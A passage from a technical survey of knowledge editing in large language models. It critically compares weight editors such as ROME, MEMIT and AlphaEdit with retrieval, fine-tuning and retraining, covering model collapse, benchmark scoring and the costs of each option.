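| MEND | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 45.7 |

After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Li and colleagues call this the "muting effect". Guessing would score about 25%, so a score of zero means the model no longer writes readable answers.

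One test question asks for the total downloads of a program that had 60 in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second. The unedited Llama 2 correctly answered 366. After 50 edits, the ROME version answered 9 and the MEMIT version 306, both in readable English. After 100 edits, the ROME version produced no output.

Li and colleagues conclude that most editors suit no more than a few dozen updates. That fits ROME, but the limits in the table range from fewer than ten edits to more than 1,000, and the same editor can perform very differently on different models. PMET left Llama 2 intact, but Mistral stopped producing output after 20 edits. The study also did not report whether the edits worked, so an editor that barely changed the model would look safe. This may be why MEND does so well in this study, even though a later one found that it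 collapsed within ten edits.

The study's figures don't match another of its conclusions, that larger models suffer less. After ten ROME edits, the two smallest Pythia models scored zero on MMLU and the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models fell below 3%, but the 1-billion-parameter model kept its 25%. Unedited Pythia models score only 24% to 28%, about what guessing gives, so the test can detect muting but not a gradual loss of knowledge. The MEMIT results for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models are also identical, which suggests a copying error.

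Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had mixed effects on how well models withstood editing. Fifty ROME edits cut Mistral's MMLU score by 38% without instruction tuning and by 23% with it. But after 100 MEMIT edits, the tuned Mistral scored zero, while the untuned one scored 24.6%. For Llama 2 edited with ROME, tuning made almost no difference.

Li and colleagues measured safety with two tests. TruthfulQA checks whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions, and ToxiGen checks whether it recognises hateful statements. Fifty ROME edits lowered the TruthfulQA score of the tuned Mistral from 39.2% to 26.4% and that of the Llama 2 chat model from 30.2% to 25.0%. After 20 edits, both had lost about a point or less. The ToxiGen results are harder to interpret because many of the most damaged models scored either 43.3% or 56.7%. These figures add up to 100%,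 as they would if each model gave every statement the same label. Neither test measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests, so the evidence is mainly about truthfulness, which declined along with the models' other abilities.

### Weak directions in a model's hidden states

Ren and colleagues offer a theory of why small weight changes might do widespread harm. Take the hidden states that a layer produces for n pieces of text, subtract their mean, and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix H. The singular value decomposition H = UΣVᵀ finds a set of perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each with a singular value σ that measures how much the hidden states vary along it. Since u_kᵀH = σ_k v_kᵀ and v_k has length one, the squares of the n components along u_k add up to σ_k². Their typical size, as a root mean square, is therefore

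$$\mathrm{RMS}_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u_k^{T}h_i\right)^2} = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{n}}$$

An edit shifts the hidden state by Δh, and c_k = u_kᵀΔh is the part of that shift along direction k. Dividing its size by the typical signal gives the relative change rate:

$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

With 10,000 samples, √n is 100. A change of 0.02 gives R = 2 in a direction where σ is 1, so the change is twice the normal signal. Where σ is 500, the same change gives R = 0.004, or 0.4% of the signal. Singular values in real models span a much wider range. In layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest is 537.5 and the smallest is about 0.000007.

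In the worst case, every edit pushes the hidden state the same way, so the changes add up and R grows in proportion to the number of edits. After 100 edits, the example's values of R would be 200 and 0.4. If the pushes had random signs, R would typically grow with the square root of the number of edits, to about 20 and 0.04.

The theory assumes that hidden states have such weak directions, that one edit changes the states little enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions stay roughly fixed as edits accumulate. The last assumption soon failed in Llama 3.1. The ten strongest directions stayed closely aligned with the originals after ten ROME edits (a cosine of 0.97), but the cosine fell to 0.27 after 20 edits and 0.03 after 50. Ren and colleagues expect this to make real damage worse than the formula predicts. They also stress that a large R doesn't by itself imply failure,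 since a weak direction may carry nothing the model needs, and they call the theory a hypothesis that could prove false.

Their measurements only partly support it. A single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit gave R above 1 in at least 99.9% of directions in most of the layers they examined in Llama 3.1, although one such edit does not ruin a model. With MEND, R exceeded 1 in at most 14 of 4,096 directions, yet MEND collapsed first in the same study. A count of large R values therefore can't predict which method will collapse first.

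The measurements may also be faulty. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute different weight changes, but in layers 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 they appear to shift the hidden states by the same average distance, to two decimal places. The real effects of three different edits are unlikely to match so closely. This could happen if the hidden states before and after the edit came from different texts.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether R rises as performance falls over a sequence of edits. The rank correlation between R and edit success was −0.96 for MEMIT, −0.86 for ROME and −0.77 for WISE. For AlphaEdit it was −0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few measurements. None of AlphaEdit's other correlations in the main analysis was significant either. Even the strong correlations are weak evidence about what causes the damage, because R and the damage both grow with the number of edits,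 and almost anything else that accumulates over the edits would also correlate with the damage.

### Results when the model writes its own answers

The study's experiments are more convincing than its theory. Ren and colleagues let each edited model write its answers freely and had a large model, Qwen2.5-72B, judge them. The judge agreed with human raters on 96% of 250 sampled cases. They compared the edited models with Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which stores new facts as text, retrieves those that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt.

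The table shows edit success as a percentage for Llama 3.1 8B on ZsRE facts. The last column covers the whole set, which has about 1,300 facts, judging by the smallest differences between the reported percentages.

| Editor | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 80 | 74 | 69 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 73 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
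| ROME | 80 | 73 | 43 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WISE | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SCR | – | 97 | – | – | – | 91 | 85 | 84 |

ROME and MEMIT fail suddenly, and at very different points. WISE looks stable only because almost none of its edits worked. The Mirage study also found ROME and MEMIT at or near zero after 1,000 edits, so that result doesn't depend on one laboratory's set-up. Larger models failed too. On Qwen3 14B, ROME's success rate fell from 68% for single edits to 0.1% for the whole set.

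AlphaEdit's other scores are weaker than its edit success. After all the edits, its locality was 8.4%, but the unedited model scored only 14.3% on the same questions. By a stricter measure, AlphaEdit left just 1.3% of answers to unrelated questions word for word the same, compared with 46% for SCR and 100% for GRACE. AlphaEdit raised portability from the unedited model's 3.7% to 8.6%, while SCR reached 46.4%.

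Ren and colleagues tested editing on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. After 100 edits in sequence, edit success on ZsRE was 90% for SCR, 46% for AlphaEdit and 1% for ROME. They also gave the edited models five sets of mathematics problems, on which the unedited model averaged 53.5%. After ten edits, the average was 50.7% with ROME and zero with MEND. After 100, it was zero with ROME but still 53.1% with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 28.8% to 24.8%, but two other general tests hardly changed. At least up to 100 edits, AlphaEdit's results don't fit the paper's broad conclusion that weight edits consistently damage core abilities.

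An edit can affect a model's reasoning without producing the right answer. In one failure, an edit named Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model began its reasoning with "Dagobert?", rejected the name, decided that Eteocles was a Frankish king and answered Clovis I. The edit had shifted the model's reasoning towards Frankish history but had not taught it the new fact.

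News usually consists of events with several details, not single triples. Ren and colleagues tested editing on ELKEN, a dataset of such events, using GPT-4o to split each event into triples for the weight editors. After sequential editing with AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 correctly answered 14.2% of the questions about the new events, compared with 7.1% before editing and 53.0% with SCR. Locality fell from 56.7% to 20.0% with AlphaEdit and to 50.9% with SCR. ROME scored zero on both measures.

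Splitting the events into triples put weight editors at a disadvantage, because SCR received the original text. In one example from the instructions to GPT-4o, Paul Wight founds a company in Bergen and appoints Martin Allen as its chief executive. The triples include the founder, the company and the chief executive but leave out Bergen. An editor can't add a detail that is missing from its input, so part of the gap on events may come from this conversion.

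### Is the comparison with retrieval fair?

SCR has the new fact in its store and can put it straight into the prompt. The weight editors receive the same fact, except for events, and may store it however their method allows, so the comparison is fair for someone who only wants users to get the updated answer. But it doesn't test what a model knows without the store, and retrieval is easy here because the store contains only new facts, which leaves little irrelevant text to reject. Even so, SCR's success fell from 97% with ten facts to about 84% with the whole set.

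Ren and colleagues also ran a more even comparison, adding SCR's retrieval to models with edited weights. At 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit with retrieval matched SCR alone on edit success (85.3% against 84.8%) but scored only 29.5% on portability, compared with 46.3% for SCR alone. The edits had apparently made the model worse at reasoning from the retrieved text. ROME with retrieval scored zero from 100 edits onward because the model could no longer use any prompt. MEMIT with retrieval scored zero after 500 edits, although MEMIT without retrieval still had 71% success at that point, so either the two runs diverged or one of the figures is wrong.

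Retrieval takes almost no time to add a fact but is slower to answer queries. AlphaEdit took about 14 seconds per edit and then 0.83 seconds per query. SCR, which uses retrieval, took practically no time to store a fact but 1.67 seconds per query with 100 facts in the store. AlphaEdit therefore makes up the time spent on an edit after about 17 queries, including queries unrelated to any edited fact. Editing times vary widely between other methods. In Li and colleagues' timings, 100 edits to Llama 2 7B took 16.5 minutes with ROME, 40 minutes with MEMIT and just over two minutes with MEND.

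### Methods that claim thousands of edits

Ren and colleagues conclude that the damage is largely independent of the editing algorithm, but they did not test the editors with the strongest claims to stability. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran two of these, UltraEdit and RLEdit, for 20,000 edits on Llama 3 8B in 200 batches. Both remained stable. Both use a step the researchers call lifelong normalization, and removing it caused performance to collapse.

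For each edit, the editor takes two vectors from the layer it is about to change: the layer's input, and the gradient of the error at the layer's output. It joins them into one vector z and rescales every component using all the edits so far:

$$\tilde z = \frac{z - m_t}{\sigma_t}, \qquad m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{n_t}{N_t}\left(\bar z_t - m_{t-1}\right)$$

Here m_t and σ_t are the running mean and standard deviation, z̄_t is the average of the current batch, n_t is the batch's size and N_t is the total number of edits. If a component has averaged 2 over 900 edits and averages 4 in the next batch of 100, the running mean rises only to 2.2. The editor then computes the weight change by ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large changes. The rescaling keeps the inputs to that calculation at a similar size even if the model's gradients grow as edits accumulate.

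Edits in the second half of the sequence worked better when they followed the first half than when editing started at the midpoint, although one would expect early edits to make later ones harder. Ma, Chen and colleagues explain that the early edits give the editor a better estimate of the mean and spread. Their method, StableEdit, therefore begins with warm-up edits. It also corrects for correlations between the components.

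They prove that, under certain assumptions, the weight changes stay bounded in size and become nearly perpendicular to one another. Perpendicular changes interfere less and add up more slowly. If 10,000 changes of equal size all point the same way, the total is 10,000 times as long as one change, but if they are all perpendicular, it is only 100 times as long. The total still grows, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a model can take unlimited edits.

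The proof also assumes that the distribution of gradients drifts more and more slowly. Once the drift is slow, it keeps the changes small, which in turn keeps the drift slow. The researchers could not observe the true drift, but the drift of their running estimates fell quickly in every setup they tried.

Normalization seems to solve much of the stability problem, but preventing collapse does not ensure that edits work in use. RLEdit and UltraEdit both lost much of their edit success under stricter scoring.

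*MEMOIR* (2025) describes an editor designed to overwrite earlier edits as little as possible. On Llama 3 with ZsRE facts, it reports 92% edit success and 85% generalisation after 7,000 edits, and 87% and 78% after 15,000. In the same table, AlphaEdit's edit success is 2% at both points, and WISE's falls from 59% to 43%.

The other editors' figures suggest that this table used a lenient score. WISE scores 59% in the table after 7,000 edits, but Ren and colleagues, using free generation, measured only 3% on a closely related model after far fewer edits. GRACE scores 31% for generalisation, although it barely responds to rewordings in other tests. An unedited Llama 3 can get a similar figure on ZsRE through partial credit under teacher forcing. *MEMOIR*'s lead over the other editors may be real, but its 92% probably overstates the share of questions it would answer correctly in use.

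An editor can also avoid accumulated damage by leaving the weights unchanged. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) proposes LightEdit, which retrieves the new fact and lowers the probability of the model's original answer as the model writes. Such a method is limited by how well it retrieves facts. By contrast, a weight editor in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), designed for several facts about the same subject, declines after far fewer edits when the test requires the model to follow instructions. Its overall score on Llama 3.1 fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40, and the paper recommends it only for short to medium sequences of edits.

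### Why AlphaEdit's results differ so much

In the study by Ren and colleagues, AlphaEdit still had a 74% edit success rate after 1,000 edits, but in Anand's experiments the same number of edits reduced Qwen2.5 7B to chance accuracy on MMLU. The choice of model partly explains the difference. Ren and colleagues found that AlphaEdit scored practically zero after sequential edits to Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, even with its authors' code, although single edits to these models succeeded 24% to 51% of the time. On Llama 2 13B, its success rate after sequential edits was 28%.

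Results also depend on the editing method's settings. Ren and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on Llama 3.1 with two strengths of its penalty on large weight changes. The table gives edit success in per cent.

| Penalty | ZsRE, single edits | ZsRE, all in sequence | Wiki-CounterFact, single edits | Wiki-CounterFact, all in sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86.6 | 37.2 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 44.9 | 19.8 |

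A weak penalty makes single edits stronger, but the edits do more damage as they accumulate. A researcher who tunes AlphaEdit on single edits would therefore choose the setting that fails sooner. Results also depend heavily on the dataset. The same model and penalty gave 66.7% on one dataset and 19.8% on the other.

AlphaEdit uses a fixed threshold to choose which directions it may change, which could explain why results differ between models. Hidden states differ in scale from model to model, so the same threshold may leave too many directions free in one model and too few in another. Ren and colleagues kept the threshold fixed, so their experiments can't confirm this. Anand also used fewer text samples than usual to estimate which directions to protect. A claim that AlphaEdit can take 1,000 edits is therefore meaningful only for a particular model, set of facts and settings.

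### Fine-tuning an edited model

Later fine-tuning may erase even a successful edit. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-J, GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND. They then fine-tuned the models on common-sense questions or on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, and compared 254 configurations in all. None of the fine-tuning was meant to change the edited facts.

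They either trained all the weights or used LoRA or its variant DoRA, which adjusts the magnitude and direction of the weights separately. The table shows edit success in per cent for 1,000 ZsRE edits, before and after fine-tuning on the common-sense questions.

| Model | Editor | Before | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
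| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

Fine-tuning with DoRA cut MEND's success on Llama 2 from 71.2% to 53.0%, a relative loss of 26%, compared with 10% for MEMIT and 45% for AlphaEdit. Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's edits are more fragile than those of MEMIT, the other locate-then-edit method. But MEMIT started with a much lower success rate on Llama 2, and after DoRA the three editors scored within about seven points of one another. GPT-J gives a better comparison because MEMIT and AlphaEdit both started near 99% with 1,000 edits, and their losses were similar. With 10,000 edits, however, LoRA cut MEMIT's success from 96.6% to 66.5% and AlphaEdit's from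 89.8% to 50.0%, so AlphaEdit does seem more fragile at that scale.

Scoring affects these results too. For the 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, LoRA fine-tuning lowered the score by 30 points on ZsRE but by less than five on CounterFact, which has a more lenient scoring rule. After full fine-tuning, Llama 2 scored 10% to 24% on ZsRE, lower than many unedited models score through partial credit. Training on multiple-choice questions may have changed how the model phrases its answers, which would lower the score even where an edit survived.

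Cheng and colleagues also count individual losses with an "edit flip ratio":

$$\mathrm{EFR} = \frac{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning but fail afterwards}}{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning}}$$

The paper's headline figure for the share of edits lost is 25.3%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J followed by LoRA. But average success fell by 40 points. If both measures count the same successes, this is impossible, because the net loss can't exceed the number of edits lost. For DoRA, the paper reports that no edits were lost, yet success fell by 66 points. The success scores before and after fine-tuning are therefore safer evidence than the reported share of edits lost.

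**Why edits disappear.** Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning moves hidden states much further than editing does, across more layers and in a nearly perpendicular direction. They suggest that AlphaEdit is vulnerable because it writes into directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without increasing its error. But if the error doesn't depend on those directions, reducing it doesn't require changing them either. Fine-tuning may instead alter the layers before the edited one. The subject's name would then produce a different key, and the edited layer would no longer return the new value, even if its own weights had hardly changed.

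Cheng and colleagues' paper reports that training all of Llama 2's layers removed far fewer edits than training only some of them, but this result may be an error. For 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, the paper reports that success fell from 100% to 57.8% after training only the edited layers, to 60.3% after training only the others, and to 90.6% after training all of them. The 90.6% figure and the matching one for 100 edits are identical to the paper's results for GPT-2 XL with DoRA. Elsewhere in the paper, Llama 2 keeps only 49% to 57% of these edits after training on all layers. If those figures are correct, training all layers removes at least as many edits as training some of them.

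Losing an edit doesn't always bring back the old fact. One edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered London. The paper lists the Darrieux edit both as one that survived fine-tuning and as one that worked only afterwards. In the second case, the edited model gave her mother tongue as "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" after it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that other edits in the same batch had suppressed the word "English" until fine-tuning erased them. Someone who fine-tunes an edited model therefore has to test the edits again, including those that failed the first time.

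## Editing compared with retrieval, further training and retraining

If a language model names the wrong prime minister, its developer can edit the weights, but can also train a new model from scratch, train the existing one further, have it retrieve the right name from an external data store, or include the name in the instructions that come before every conversation.

The best argument for editing is speed. ROME changes a fact in about two seconds, while a new model takes months to build and is already out of date when it is released. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training data for Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, ended in August 2025. The data for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, ended in January 2026.

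Retraining also processes far more text than is needed to state the facts that have changed. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) turned five months of changes to Wikidata into questions and answers totalling 6.9 million tokens. Llama 3's original training used 15 trillion tokens, about two million times as many.

An edited model answers at its usual speed, because a weight edit adds nothing to the prompt. It needs no document store or internet connection, so someone can run the corrected model offline on a laptop. Editing is also meant to give control over single facts, which further training doesn't offer. For example, training models on synthetic documents also made them more inclined to treat Harry Potter as real.

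Hase and colleagues describe twelve problems with editing but still write that editing methods "now seem necessary", because changes to pretraining or fine-tuning don't appear to update facts, remove sensitive information or correct single mistakes efficiently. This argument compares editing only with other kinds of training, so it leaves open whether retrieval could work instead, at least for updates and corrections. Hase and colleagues also warn that studies seldom control for how much computing each editor uses, and that the computing needed for many edits could add up.

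### The objections in "Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon"

*Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* (Pinter and Elhadad, 2023) rejects editing as a way to keep models factual, however well any single method performs. The paper is an opinion piece without experiments, so the strength of its argument depends on its premises.

**Models are poor fact stores.** In a 2019 test with 51,000 fact triples, the best language model gave the right answer about 26.5% of the time. Later studies found that even this score depended on one-word answers and on how the question was worded. Models answer best on facts that their training text mentions often and are unreliable on rare ones. Pinter and Elhadad add that a fact store should be consistent, draw inferences and explain its answers, which they judge the models of 2023 could not do.

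A score from 2019 tells us little about current models, but the point about rare facts has held up better. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes a typical model's knowledge as "thin on anything rare, recent, or niche". An unreliable source of facts can still be worth correcting, because people ask chatbots for facts anyway, and a wrong helpline number does harm whether or not the model also gets obscure facts wrong.

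Pinter and Elhadad make the related objection that language models are built to continue text plausibly, so if most people wrote that Los Angeles was the capital of California, a model ought to write that too. Some questions also have no right answer to insert. A model asked which government agency faked the moon landing should challenge the question, and no fact triple can express that. This is a good reason not to use editing for such questions, but it doesn't count against correcting the name of a prime minister.

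**Facts change too fast.** Pinter and Elhadad count over 100 million notable facts, based on the 107,323,022 items in Wikidata in October 2023. The true number is larger, because one item, such as a person or a city, can have many facts attached to it. But most facts stay the same from year to year, and a developer only needs to update those that change and that somebody will ask about.

Thede and colleagues' collection gives a rough idea of how fast facts change. It has 506,035 questions for February to June 2024, or about 3,350 a day. Many of these concern old facts newly added to Wikidata, such as the name of Omar Khayyám's doctoral advisor. On the other hand, the collection leaves out many changes, including those with names in non-Roman scripts.

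Editing methods are fast enough to keep up with these changes. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured AlphaEdit at 14.2 seconds per edit and a fine-tuning method at 0.54 seconds, both on Llama 3 8B with facts from this collection. At those rates, AlphaEdit would need 83 days to write all 506,035 facts, and fine-tuning would need just over three. Both would finish well within the five months in which the changes arrived, but so many edits would damage the model.

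Nobody can edit every fact, so whoever chooses what to fix will probably favour famous subjects. Pinter and Elhadad point out that an edit may also change obscure facts by accident, and that nobody thinks to check them.

Every method involves such a choice. Developers also choose the training data, and search engines rank some pages above others. The double risk is more specific to methods that change weights. Baser and colleagues found strong links between facts about different subjects, and a standard locality test would miss many of them. Adding a document to a retrieval store does not change what the model has already learned about obscure subjects.

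**Consistent updating is computationally hard.** A model that learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also learn that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Pinter and Elhadad cite proofs that keeping a set of beliefs consistent is NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. They conclude that editing can at best be roughly consistent.

These proofs concern the worst case. Adding one child to a family tree affects only a handful of other facts, which are easy to work out. The hard cases are equally hard for anyone who maintains a database or trains a model. Retrieval only postpones the problem. It adds a sentence about Jack to the store, and the model has to work out the rest when someone asks, perhaps with an older page about the family also in its context. The proofs therefore don't favor any method. A better reason to prefer retrieval is that weight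 editors have done poorly on tests of ripple effects.

Pinter and Elhadad recommend three alternatives that are better defined than editing. With retrieval, correcting a fact means updating a database, and the model can cite its source. Concept erasure removes a general attribute, such as gender, from a model's internal vectors so that it can't bias the output. Attribution links each generated statement to a source that a reader can check.

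Of these, only retrieval does the same job as an edit. Concept erasure can't supply the name of a new prime minister, and attribution can expose a wrong answer but doesn't replace it. Pinter and Elhadad also discuss continual training and concede that it shares many of editing's problems.

They also acknowledge the limits of retrieval. A reader often can't tell whether a sentence came from the documents or from the model's weights, and a fact repeated many times in the training data may override the retrieved text even when it is obsolete. In a 2022 test on current events, GPT-3 often used the retrieved news correctly but in many cases still gave outdated answers. That model is old, but later experiments also found that models easily abandon facts placed in a prompt when a user disputes them.

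Finally, they worry that editing encourages people to trust models for facts. It might, but a chatbot that cites web pages probably encourages that trust at least as much.

### Half a million changes from Wikidata

Thede and colleagues used their collection, WikiBigEdit, to compare editing with retrieval and further training. Their software compares two snapshots of Wikidata and keeps the triples that are new or changed in the later one. It drops ambiguous cases, such as a subject and relation with several objects, and GPT-3.5 turns the rest into questions. Other questions are rewordings of these, some in the voice of a detective or a pirate, or test similar facts that should stay the same. Two-step questions combine two of the new facts, such as that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod.

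The researchers fed the facts in eight batches to five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B. Before any update, the models failed on about 82% of the questions. The editing methods were ROME, a corrected version of ROME, MEMIT and WISE. For retrieval, the researchers stored the questions with their answers and put the two most similar entries into the prompt.

ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE, which is meant for long sequences of updates, lasted longer, but on Llama 2 7B its accuracy had fallen back to that of the unedited model by 10,000 updates. Retrieval still gave correct answers to almost all the original questions after all 506,035 updates, as well as to 78.6% of the rewordings and 66.2% of the questions in other voices. It at most doubled the time per answer.

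The near-perfect score is less impressive because the store contained the exact questions used in the test. The reworded questions are a fairer test, and on those, retrieval showed something similar to forgetting: it got worse at finding older facts as newer ones were added to the store.

Retrieval hardly helped with two-step questions. The question about podcasts, for example, doesn't mention the iPod, so a single search is unlikely to find who makes it. The system found both facts in only about 10% of cases. A model that searches again after reading the first result should do better. But even with both facts in the prompt, these models did little better than with one, so a second search wouldn't solve the whole problem.

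Thede and colleagues also trained the models further with LoRA, going through each batch ten times. This worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates. After that, the models forgot earlier facts, and accuracy fell to the unedited model's level or below. In another version, the researchers blended the new LoRA weights with the old ones after each batch, using a mixing weight of 0.25. This version learned more slowly at first, but it overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 updates and forgot little.

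Neither version of LoRA makes answers slower, and both did better over the whole collection than the specialised editors. Retrieval still did far better than everything else on single facts. The study didn't include AlphaEdit or the newer editors RLEdit and UltraEdit, so it is better evidence of the limits of older methods than of the limits of editing in general.

### Fine-tuning as a rival to specialised editors

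Editing papers usually include fine-tuning as a weak baseline that loses old facts and damages the model. Yang, who also led the Mirage study, and colleagues argue that most of these papers ran it badly, training the model on one fact until it had memorised it, then moving on to the next and never going back. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set several times and averages the corrections from a small group of examples at each step.

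The researchers taught Llama 3 8B 1,000 ZsRE facts in five groups of 200. When they trained on one fact at a time, the model retained 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first, because later facts had overwritten earlier ones. After five passes through the whole set, it retained between 97% and 99% of every group.

Yang and colleagues then tested which part of the model to train, trying 160 locations in Llama 3, five in each of its 32 layers. Edits at almost all of them succeeded nearly every time, which undercuts the idea behind locate-then-edit that an edit works best where the fact is stored. The location did affect how well the edited model answered reworded questions and how much general ability it lost. For Llama 3, they chose one matrix in layer 22, well above the layers that locate-then-edit methods usually change.

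The resulting method, LocFT-BF, is ordinary fine-tuning restricted to a chosen part of the model. The table compares it with other editors after 3,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Llama 3 8B. The models wrote their answers freely under the WILD protocol, so lenient scoring doesn't explain the results. General ability is the average score on five standard tests.

| Editor | Edit success | Generalisation | General ability | Seconds per edit |
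| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 57.3 | – |
| MEMIT | 10.8 | 10.8 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| WISE | 30.3 | 27.0 | – | 15.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.7 | 51.2 | 54.1 | 14.2 |
| RLEdit | 71.1 | 63.3 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| UltraEdit | 72.7 | 65.4 | 58.0 | 0.2 |
| LocFT-BF | 98.9 | 73.8 | 56.9 | 0.5 |

LocFT-BF had the highest edit success in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. It also handled more edits than the other methods. Models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit lost general ability sharply beyond 20,000 edits, while LocFT-BF still had near-perfect edit success at 100,000. With 100,000 ZsRE facts edited into Qwen2.5 72B, edit success was 99.8%, and the general ability score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5.

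In that test, the model answered only 57.6% of reworded questions correctly, so it had learned many of the facts in only one wording. On CounterFact, whose rewordings begin with irrelevant text, Qwen2.5 7B got 99.7% of the original prompts right but only 11.8% of the reworded ones. Yang and colleagues report large gains from adding such text to the training examples. They didn't measure locality or portability in these comparisons, so we can't tell from the results how the method affects neighbouring facts or whether the model can reason from the new ones. In UniEdit, models handled the consequences of new facts better after plain fine-tuning than after AlphaEdit, but far less well than when the facts were in the prompt.

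There is also a question of fairness. LocFT-BF goes through the whole set of facts repeatedly, while a sequential editor handles each batch once and can't return to it. Real corrections arrive over time. Yang and colleagues suggest adding each new batch to all the earlier ones and fine-tuning on the whole collection again. With k batches of equal size, the method then has to process

$$1 + 2 + \dots + k = \frac{k(k+1)}{2}$$

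batches instead of k. For the five months of Wikidata changes, weekly updates would mean 22 batches, so fine-tuning would process 253 batches' worth of facts. Three days of computing would become about five weeks. That is affordable for a small model, but the cost per new fact keeps rising. Thede and colleagues' experiment with plain LoRA shows what can happen without this repetition, and their blending of old and new weights is a cheaper way to limit the loss.

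Careful fine-tuning is now the standard that specialised methods of editing weights must outperform. It also needs less preparation, because it doesn't require a trained editing network or statistics gathered from Wikipedia text.

### Weighing the options

The next table compares the options. Its accuracy figures for the two kinds of weight change come from the Llama 3 test with 3,000 WikiBigEdit facts.

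| Option | Accuracy on the new fact | Cost | Delay | Side effects | Can the user see the source? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line in the prompt | High, unless a user disputes it | A few tokens in every conversation | Minutes | Few, but there is limited room | Only if the developer publishes the prompt |
| Retrieval or web search | High when the search finds the fact | Almost nothing per fact, but slower answers | Minutes after the source changes | Bad or conflicting documents | Yes |
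| Specialised weight edit | 11% to 73% | 0.2 to 15 seconds per fact | Seconds, plus testing | From slight to total collapse | No |
| Fine-tuning on the facts | 99%, or 74% when reworded | About half a second per fact | Seconds to days, plus testing | Small loss of general ability, effect on related facts unclear | No |
| Retraining | Good for facts that many texts mention | A full training run | Months | The whole model changes | No |

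People who argue for editing on cost usually compare the price of one edit with the price of a whole new model. Retraining a model just to correct one fact is far too expensive. But companies train new models mainly to make them more capable, and including newer facts adds almost nothing to the cost. A company that will release a new model in a few months anyway needs the edit only until then.

A busy service that edits its model instead of using retrieval soon makes up the time spent on the edit. In the comparison with SCR, AlphaEdit did so after about 17 queries, and a faster editor would need fewer. That figure leaves out testing, which probably takes more work than the edit. After changing the weights, a careful developer has to check the new answer in free generation, the neighbouring facts and the model's general ability, because an edit can damage any of them. Adding a document to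 a store doesn't alter the model, so the developer mainly has to check that the search finds it. Making edits in large batches reduces the testing needed per edit, but each correction then has to wait for the next batch, so editing loses some of its advantage in speed.

For a few facts, adding a line to the prompt takes even fewer resources. An average question and answer in WikiBigEdit is about 14 tokens, so 100 corrections would add roughly 1,400 tokens. The whole collection would add 6.9 million tokens to every conversation, so only retrieval or a change to the weights is practical at that size.

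Facts kept outside the weights are also easier to trace. After a weight edit, a user who reads that Darrieux's mother tongue is English can't tell whether the answer came from the original training, a deliberate correction or a side effect of another edit. The developer can log edits, but the log doesn't show which ones influenced a particular answer. A retrieved page gives the user a source to check, though the model may still have mixed in information from its weights.

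### How developers keep their models current

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on text in the prompt and on search. Anthropic's *System Prompts* reproduces the standing instructions for the Claude apps. The prompt for Claude Opus 4, from 2025, states that Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris in the 2024 election and took office on January 20, 2025. Editing papers often use a change of president as an example, and Anthropic handled this one with a few lines of text. The model's reliable knowledge extended to the end of January 2025, so its training data probably included reports of the election, but far more text that named Joe Biden as president.

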